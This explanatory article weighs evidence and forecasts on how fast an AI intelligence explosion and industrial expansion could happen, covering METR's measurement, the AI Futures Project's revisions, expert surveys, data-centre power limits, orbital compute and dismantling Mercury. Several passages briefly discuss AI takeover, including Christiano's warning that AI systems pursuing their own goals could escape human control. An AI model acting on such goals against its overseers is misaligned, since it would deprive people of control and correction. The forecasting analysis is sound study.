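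Progress can still speed up when the loop is below the threshold if a company keeps adding other research inputs, such as people and chips. In the 9% case, a company that expands those inputs by about 5.5% for every point can hold its pace, and one that expands them faster can accelerate. AI companies have been expanding very quickly. METR and Cunningham's team can both be right because METR measured the speed of progress while Anthropic was growing, and Cunningham's team asked what would happen if the growth in people and chips stopped.

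Their 9% could easily be wrong, and they call the calculation rough. It is sensitive to the estimated productivity gain. For example, if the index rose 15 points (again an invented figure) while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 8.7%. If the gain was instead 12-fold, as Anthropic's staff report, each point raised it by about 18%, and the loop is already strong enough. The answer to one of the most important questions about takeoff thus depends on how far to trust the kind of self-report that METR considers very weak.

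The paper also reports signs that the figure is rising, and it doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Newer models have appeared since September. But it notes that shortages of electricity or money could limit the growth in computing power that better algorithms have depended on. Governments could also slow development.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was more sceptical that same month, arguing that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to run away. Going from 9% to 15% takes an increase of only about 1.7 times, so even people who doubt that a runaway has started disagree widely about how close it is. If the loop is strengthening, a shortfall of 1.7 times could disappear within a few model generations, while one of 10 times might never disappear.

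The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress is becoming more expensive. This is compatible with METR's result, since a company that quadruples its spending while the cost per unit doubles will still progress twice as fast. But it is evidence against the view that the loop already sustains itself, because if progress accelerated on a fixed budget, each unit would cost less than the last. Rising costs suggest that progress still depends heavily on increased spending. They aren't conclusive, because a company in a race may also pay extra for speed by running many overlapping experiments at once instead of fewer in sequence.

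Even a loop that passed the threshold might not lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help an AI find better algorithms and do well on research benchmarks, from broad ones, which make it useful across the economy. Better algorithms may improve narrow capabilities much more than broad ones. The loop needs only narrow capabilities to continue, so AI could become extremely good at improving AI while its skill at negotiating a contract or running a hospital improved at about the same rate as before.

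METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, so it is closer to measuring narrow capabilities than broad ones. A superintelligence has to be better than people at virtually everything, so the takeoff would last until its slowest important ability caught up.

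## What do forecasters predict, and how good is their record?

METR's report covers one company up to October 2026, so predicting a takeoff requires guessing how the trend will continue. Several groups have published their guesses as dates and probabilities. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the easiest to check because this small research organisation has published its models, publicly revised its dates and graded its own predictions.

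### A scenario for 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about an invented company called OpenBrain. In the story, AI automates all of the company's coding and then becomes superintelligent, both during 2027. The story is based on numerical forecasts of when this will happen and how long it will take.

The AI 2027 team didn't expect events to go exactly as they do in the story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving maybe 10% or 20% to the particular goal that the story's AI ends up with, since any single guess about an AI's exact goal is likely to be wrong. The story's dates were also earlier than most of the team expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the date by which he gave it a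 50% chance of having happened) was already 2028. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning about four futures in five would go more slowly.

Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year, which is compatible with a later median. If he gave 10% to the years before 2027, 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028 and 45% to later years, 2027 would be the most likely year, but there would be a 65% chance that the explosion comes after it.

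To forecast the length of the takeoff, the authors split it into steps and estimated how long each would take human researchers without AI, and how much AI would speed up the work. The first step begins with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. It ends with an AI that can do all of AI research. A sympathetic reader of the newsletter Interconnects estimated that humans alone would need maybe five years for this step. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, those five years of work take six months, and the next step starts with better AI.

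### What was wrong with the first model

The pseudonymous blogger titotal wrote the most detailed technical criticism of the model behind the story's dates. The model extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes five months, all the doublings together take less than 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. AI would therefore reach any task length within about four years, whether a superhuman coder has to handle tasks of a month or a century. The assumed shape of the curve largely determines the date, and titotal objected that the forecasters had given little evidence for that shape.

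The AI Futures Project answered that AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of every length, so the measure must reach infinity at some point. That is a reasonable argument that the curve will bend upwards one day, but it doesn't show that the bend has to come in the 2020s. The group also replied that the criticism didn't refute its main claim, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges that some of titotal's points were useful in building a replacement model.

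The replacement, called the AI Futures Model, came out in December 2025. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. (If task lengths grew at a steady exponential rate, the old model had given September 2028, so the team described the change as three to five years.) The five years broke down roughly as follows:

- Two years came from expecting less help from AI before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research, the β in Jones's equation, and it also had a bug.
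- One year came from including the computing power that experiments need.
- One year came from expecting companies to add chips and staff more slowly.
- One year came from new estimates of other parameters.

The authors moved the date by years mainly because they found mistakes and omissions in their own work, and very little of the change came from new information about AI. Their personal forecasts, which already allowed for unknown errors in the model, moved by only about two years.

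### Three stages

The new model divides the road to superintelligence into three stages.

1. AI automates coding. This stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version of the model found this date by extending METR's trend, with adjustments for the supply of chips and staff and for AI's help with research.
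2. AI automates research taste. The model assumes that the best researchers learn about 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher, and estimates how quickly AI will climb through that range. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), at which point a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers. This may lead to an explosion, or it may fizzle out until the company gets more chips.

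The third stage depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than further gains in software efficiency get harder. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of software efficiency makes research taste about 1.19 (2^0.248) times as good and the next percentage gain about 1.24 (2^0.315) times as hard to get. Because the difficulty grows slightly faster than the taste, each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last if nothing else helps. In the old model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.

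If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months in the old model and 45 months in the new one. But the settings are very uncertain, and in 38% of the new model's simulations each doubling is shorter than the last. The company also keeps adding chips, so superintelligence can arrive within a few years even when taste alone would not be enough.

Overall, the model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it would take less than three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. By February 2026, his median estimate for this transition was about two years and Kokotajlo's was about one (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*).

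These figures count from when AI can do all the coding, which is probably before it matches people at everything else. If so, going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less time than the figures suggest, and could take months even if the whole period lasts two years.

### A year of revisions

The medians for full coding automation have moved in both directions:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
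|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April 2026 change came mostly from new evidence. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that task lengths were doubling about every four months, not every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate.

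By August the team no longer wanted to rely mainly on task lengths, since nobody knows which length corresponds to an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the team prefers, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

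Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff imply after a correction, the date is November 2027. If uplift in August was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date is spring 2030. Both alternatives are within the range that informed people were discussing, so the forecast date varies by about two and a half years depending on inputs that nobody has measured well.

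The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also lowered the probability of very fast takeoffs, because its model now included the time it takes to retrain an AI with better algorithms. This is the generation time that Ord thought the standard equations left out. The third author, Brendan Halstead, went further in his own forecast and gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would make the takeoff last at least six months.

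On 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings. All of them now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

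The team used several methods to reach this forecast. Extending the recent growth in research taste gives SAR between July and September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the staff's own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. In the simulations from the team's own model that matched METR's estimate, the median date for SAR is February 2027.

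The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on data from one company. The last method also bases its answer on a small set of unusual runs of a model whose forecast was just badly wrong, and the authors couldn't firmly conclude why. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, the speed-up from AI is less than 1.5, and the filter would keep different runs.

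Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks forecasters who changed their minds so much over one report should have done so earlier, since the companies had been saying similar things for months.

Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where the work is messier than a benchmark. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This is strong evidence against forecasts that depend on task lengths. It is weaker evidence against the November forecast, which starts from the measured pace of progress, though that pace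 was also measured mainly on well-specified tasks.

### Grading the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared *AI 2027* with what had actually happened. Across the quantities they could measure, progress averaged about 65% of the pace in the story. They revised this to about 75% as more data came in, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

Individual results varied widely around the average. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Most qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule, including coding agents that work for hours on their own and consumer agents that few people use.

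The blog Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. The scenario's authors estimated uplift, which matters most for a takeoff, at only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which is relevant because customers pay for AI that does useful work.

Nine months later, the team calculated from METR's report that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the story. In February, a very similar measure had been the furthest behind. AI improved a lot in those months, but such a large swing also suggests that nobody could measure the speed-up well in February, and perhaps not in November either.

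More importantly, none of these grades tests the takeoff prediction. They cover 2025 and part of 2026, when people still do most of the research even in the story. A forecaster could get every revenue figure right and still be wrong about what happens once AI does the research alone.

### Other forecasts

Paul Christiano, who made the case for gradual change in 2018, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A takeover, unlike a takeoff, is about who is in charge. He means that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and people could no more stop them than a private citizen can stop the US military. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50%.

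In an interview quoted by Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he puts the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third, on the current path and without a slowdown. His reasons include METR's report and AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science. He says the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting slower progress. He sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

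This is very different from the "slow takeoff" he once defended. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by his test, because output would not have first doubled over a four-year period.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* was published in September 2026, and its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It gives no date or probability for an explosion. It calls the evidence preliminary and mixed, and concludes that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one now.

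In one of its calculations, AI progress would be ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation, provided the returns to research stay between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else gets in the way. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law. The paper therefore recommends preparing in advance, with measures such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, ways to pause particular research in data centres, and emergency plans. These measures make sense even if an explosion is fairly unlikely.

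The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

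Surveys rarely ask how long a takeoff would last. The closest recent one is a pilot by METR (2025) and the same institute. It asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how that would affect society, if tests of AI produced various hypothetical results. Eighteen people are too few to represent the field, and they answered more than a year before METR measured anything inside Anthropic.

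### Why some say 2027 and others 2050

These forecasts are about different things:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Assuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR: AI can replace all the human researchers at an AI company | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
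| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence: much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AGI: beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

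Part of the gap comes from different definitions. SAR has to master one profession, and it can exist inside a company before anyone outside knows about it. The panel's AGI has to master every office job and be on sale at a reasonable price, and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies.

Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. TED-AI is in one respect harder to reach than the panel's AGI, because it has to match top experts rather than 90th-percentile professionals. Yet the panel gives only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. Dropping that assumption makes its forecast later. If the chance of AGI by 2100 is 80%, the panel's 50% chance by 2050 falls to about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and a rough interpolation puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s.

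The panel answered about six months before METR's report, and some members would surely give earlier dates now. That probably accounts for a few years of the difference. In the same spring, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for full coding automation were already 2028 and 2030.

The methods differ too. The AI Futures Project extends measurements from AI companies to project what would happen if the trend continued. Panel members can use any method, and they have to allow for wars, regulation, recessions and trends that stop. Wording can also greatly affect survey answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together.

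Experts still disagree about how far AI will get, and how soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the panel, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 2050 therefore doesn't mean experts agree that AGI will arrive around 2050.

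### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters as a group have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI did so that month (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The institute's 2026 panel expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR already measured just over three hours for a new Anthropic model.

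Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", probably the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, compared the computing power available to AI developers with what the human brain might need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that many of the report's assumptions were good, but that its central date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. The method was sound, but a few inputs were wrong because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than that family of models assumed. An updated version of a successor to Cotra's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

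People who predicted that growth would level off have also done badly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a team from Wharton, a business school, that fitted curves to METR's graph in early 2026 and predicted that it would flatten. The next model released was far above the predicted line. Growth must flatten eventually, but we can't tell from that alone when it will. Even Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not.

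Forecasts have also predicted progress too early. In 1988 Hans Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in most of its numerical predictions for 2025. Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, but the best model scored 81%.

The recent misses justify moving cautious forecasts earlier, particularly for benchmarks and for tasks whose answers a computer can check, but they don't show that the most aggressive forecaster is always right. They are weaker evidence about how long a takeoff will last, because no forecast of that has reached its date yet.

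Nor does one miss at 4% show that a model is worthless, since a good forecaster should see about one in 25 such events happen. But it should make people trust the model less. Suppose that before November someone gave a 20% chance that the AI Futures Model was badly wrong, and thought that in that case a speed-up of 1.7 had a 30% chance. After seeing that speed-up, they should raise the 20% to about 65%. (The 20% and 30% are invented.)

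### Ranges and conditions

Since small changes in the inputs can move the date by years, a single date tells a reader very little. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead publish a whole distribution instead. In August 2026, their forecasts for an Automated Coder were:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
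| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three work together, use the same model and have seen much the same evidence. Their early dates are only months apart, but their late dates differ by up to forty years, depending on how much each allows for obstacles that the model leaves out. The medians alone don't show that Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would not have automated coding by 2070.

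Takeoff forecasters have no past cases to check their probabilities against, unlike weather forecasters, who can count how often it rains after they predict a 70% chance of it. Christiano says he has no quantitative model of an AI takeover and no set of similar events to compare it with, so any number for it is a subjective opinion. The evidence is also patchy, and the November forecasts rest partly on trust in METR's judgement because of Anthropic's redactions. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research speed Tadepalli used, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

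The strongest condition on these forecasts is that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project wasn't clear about this. Its supporting documents implied that the dates took government action into account, while some of the authors assumed there would be none. It now forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown can differ greatly from one that allows for a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, but also sees a 50% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past 2027. The forecaster's overall chance of SAR in 2027 is then 30%. The forecaster could sincerely say both that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no slowdown and that it probably won't arrive that year.

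The condition also makes the forecasts harder to grade. Christiano and the AI Futures Project published theirs partly to persuade companies and governments to slow down. If they succeed and 2027 passes without SAR, nobody will be able to tell whether their forecasts were right.

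## How fast could a superintelligence build things, on Earth and in space?

If an AI company automates all of its research in 2027, its AI will still start with that year's factories, mines and power lines. The AI would need new ones to leave Earth by rocket or to change much on it.

Better thinking speeds up only part of that work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much as a human, because it would work ten times as fast and wouldn't stop for nights or weekends (quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog, Noahpinion, in November 2026). Suppose a new kind of factory takes two years to design and three to build. Designers who are 50 times as productive would need about two weeks, so the factory would open after a little over three years instead of five.

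Some of those three years is also spent waiting for decisions or redoing badly planned work, and a superintelligence could cut much of that. But concrete still needs time to set, and turning a silicon wafer into finished chips takes about three months in a factory.

Experiments could also cause delays. To test whether its AI chips would survive in orbit, Google used a proton beam on the ground to give them five years' worth of radiation, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* It still launched a satellite to test them in real conditions, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*, reports that those experiments will last a year. Even a superintelligence might have to wait that long if it couldn't predict the results.

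### Power lines and chip packaging

AI data centres show how fast physical growth can be today. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracked 93 sites built specifically for AI in its November 2026 outlook. Their capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). At that rate, capacity doubled about every seven months.

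These sites were able to grow so fast because they started small and bought chips, turbines and transformers from industries that already existed. Now those suppliers can't keep up. The IEA expects the electricity use of all data centres to double by 2030, to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, with AI sites accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Growth is being slowed by delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies plan far more data centres than the grids can support, and the agency says "not all this prospective capacity will be built".

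Getting round one shortage often leads to another. A renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete, and transmission lines can take three to five times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Some companies have therefore put jet engines next to their data centres to generate electricity, but turbine blades are now scarce too.

None of this rules out an intelligence explosion on existing chips. The IEA also assumes that people will run these industries much as they do now, and a superintelligence might find spare capacity that people have missed. But if it wanted ten times as many chips, it would compete for parts that are already scarce.

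### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tried to estimate how much faster industry could grow with AI in charge in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. Physical output could rise tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With today's physical technology, this industry could double about once a year.
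3. Tiny machines assemble products almost atom by atom, and copy themselves in days or weeks.

The tenfold figure is largely a judgement, because no economy has ever had managers and engineers that good.

The yearly doubling has better support, since it depends on how much existing machines can produce compared with what they cost to make. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure from US input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Automation speeds up growth because a robot workforce needs no wages, so its owner can reinvest nearly everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy has 100 machines, and in a year they can make 70 more after replacing the ones that wear out. If all 70 go into further production, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. If people consume half the output,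 the stock grows by 35% a year and takes 2.3 years to double.

Davidson has also argued, in a podcast with the philosopher Will MacAskill, that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software (Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*). One reason is that twice as many robots, factories and mines can produce about twice as much without any new ideas, whereas software gets better only through new ideas, which get harder to find.

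But doubling an industry means doubling everything it depends on. If robots can copy everything in a factory except its transformers in six months, and the transformers take three years, the factory takes three years. The input-output tables count the transformers, but they describe an average over a year and don't show how long a new mine takes to open.

Doubling times of days or weeks are much more speculative. Davidson and Hadshar base them on experience curves, which show costs falling as total production grows, and on comparisons with living things. Bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour, and duckweed in a few days, so fast copying is physically possible, at least for things that can live on sunlight or sugar. But nobody has built a machine that copies itself this fast, and it would need parts that bacteria don't make, such as computer chips.

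Energy and heat would also limit growth on Earth. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet. If industry's energy use started at today's total and doubled every year, it would equal that sunlight after about 13 years, and waste heat would be a serious problem well before then.

### Decades of adoption, or a few sudden years

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from turning those methods into products and getting people to use them. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and changed how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor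 think AI will also take decades to transform the economy, because institutions change slowly and are right to be careful where mistakes can kill people.

"Normal" doesn't mean unimportant here, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category.

Their argument is strongest for AI as a tool that people decide whether to adopt, and weaker for an AI that could reorganise a factory by itself or start a competing one. In late 2025, they and some of the *AI 2027* authors agreed in a joint article that sufficiently strong AI wouldn't be a normal technology if people built and deployed it soon, but they still disagree about how likely that is. While a superintelligence depended on human workers, it would still have to deal with human institutions, because the workers' employers need permits, contracts and insurance.

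Noah Smith thinks a technology usually spreads when it becomes useful enough to be worth buying. Productivity then rises rapidly for a short time wherever people adopt it. He calls these episodes "little local Singularities" and cites research that found this pattern with electrification and computerised machines.

His view fits the history of electricity as well as Narayanan and Kapoor's does, because a change can be fast in each factory and slow across the economy. Suppose AI doubles each company's productivity in the year the company adopts it. If companies adopt it evenly over 30 years, it adds an average of about 2.3% a year to growth. If they all adopt it within three years, it adds about 26% a year. Steady progress in AI could produce either result, depending on how close together the companies' thresholds are.

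Smith doubts that people living through fast progress could tell it apart from an intelligence explosion. In three years, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an explosion. At the present pace, he expects AI to be superhuman in most areas within a few years even without one. He also thinks that halving the pace would do little to prevent an explosion, and might only delay it from 2032 to 2037.

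He is probably right about how it would feel to someone whose job AI takes over. But the difference between gradual and sudden progress matters for the departure story. If AI improves steadily, companies have years to build robots and automate factories, and the first superintelligence may find much of the industry it needs already running. If AI becomes superintelligent within a few months, it will have whatever robots existed at the start, so it may have to wait longer before it can manage without people.

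### Computers in orbit

Companies have begun putting AI chips in space, mainly for the sunlight. A solar panel in the right orbit can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground.

The AI hardware in orbit is tiny so far. Google launched the first satellite of its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. It carries four AI chips, and its solar panels supply about one kilowatt. Google plans to launch two more in 2027 to test laser links. Its long-term design has clusters of 81 satellites flying within a kilometre of a central one. Starcloud, a start-up that has also flown a test satellite, raised $250 million in August.

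SpaceX has far larger plans. On 25 November, US regulators allowed it to launch up to a million data centre satellites, called Starmind (Wall, 2026, *Green light for Starmind*). It hopes to launch the first in the third quarter of 2027. At 175 kilowatts each, the full million would have 175 gigawatts of computing, according to *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026). All the data centres on Earth have about 120 gigawatts today.

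The licence allows up to a million satellites, but it requires SpaceX to launch only the first by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035 and half of the total by November 2038. Only about 17,000 satellites of any kind are in space now. Head Topics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026) notes that operators sometimes ask for more than they intend to launch. SpaceX sought permission for 42,000 satellites for Starlink, its internet network, and has just over 11,000 in orbit.

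Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, can carry up to 60 of the next Starlink satellites. If it could carry as many Starminds, launching a million would take about 16,700 flights. If they last about five years, as Starlink satellites do, SpaceX would need about 3,300 launches a year to replace them. Its record is 165 orbital flights in a year. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that Musk is aiming for 30 Starship launches a day by 2030.

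Price is a problem too. Launching a kilogram currently costs $1,500 to $2,900, and Google's engineers think the price needs to fall to about $200. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues calculate in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) that at $200 per kilogram, launch would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt of power, spread over a satellite's lifetime. That is similar to the $570 to $3,000 a year that US data centres pay for a kilowatt of electricity. At $1,500 per kilogram, launch would cost about $6,100 a year per kilowatt.

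SpaceX's price has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. A fall from $1,500 to $200 takes nine doublings. The paper projects that this will happen by about 2035 if the trend holds, which would require around 180 Starship launches a year.

Cooling is hard for a different reason. Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite has to radiate all of it:

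Power radiated = area × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

At 370 kelvin (97°C), a radiator emits about 1,060 watts per square metre. A 100-kilowatt satellite therefore needs about 94 square metres of radiating surface, or a 47-square-metre panel that radiates from both sides. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) considers this plausible, but his calculation leaves out the heat the panel absorbs.

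He is more pessimistic about communication. Training a large model means moving huge amounts of data between thousands of chips. Suppose half of a group of 8,000 computers all send data to the other half. By his formulas, the data would have at least 4,000 paths in a ground data centre, about 400 between satellites arranged in a cube, and about 90 between satellites in a flat grid. He concludes that running finished models in orbit may be feasible, but that training the most advanced ones there is unlikely to compete with training them on the ground.

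An AI that moved into orbit might therefore be able to keep running but have trouble training a better successor. Its hardware would also wear out in about five years, and all the replacements would come from Earth.

### Taking Mercury apart

To stop depending on Earth, an AI would have to make its own equipment from material in space. The best-known calculation of how this might go is by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted to show how easily an alien civilisation could have reached us, so they asked how humans might send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Their answer, in Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, starts by turning the planet Mercury into solar collectors:

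1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. They use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into space.
3. Other machines turn half of the material into solar collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun, which takes five years.
4. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, where it pays for more mining.

Under the paper's assumptions, this loop grows quickly: in five years, the first square kilometre of collectors could power enough mining to build about 670 more. About 9 gigawatts of sunlight fall on a square kilometre at Mercury's distance from the Sun. A third becomes usable power, and a tenth of that goes into lifting material, which takes 9 megajoules per kilogram. That lifts about 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material becomes new collectors, which need 3.9 kilograms per square metre. The calculation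 ignores Mercury's long nights.

In the model, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the material is removed in the last four years. The total depends heavily on the assumed five-year manufacturing time, although Armstrong and Sandberg say the details matter little as long as the loop works. With a manufacturing time of six months and everything else unchanged, a rough calculation gives a total of five or six years. Their claim does hold for the size of the first array, since a larger one would save only a few years.

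The collectors then power the launch. If each probe needs to deliver only a 30-gram self-copying machine, launching probes to every reachable galaxy takes at most six hours of the Sun's output, which gives the paper its title. If the machine weighs 500 tonnes, as in a design from 1980, the launches take between 754 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

Some of these steps are much closer to existing engineering than others:

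| Step | What people can do now | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on Mercury | Make solar panels and put spacecraft in orbit around Mercury | Machines that can land there and build a square kilometre of panels |
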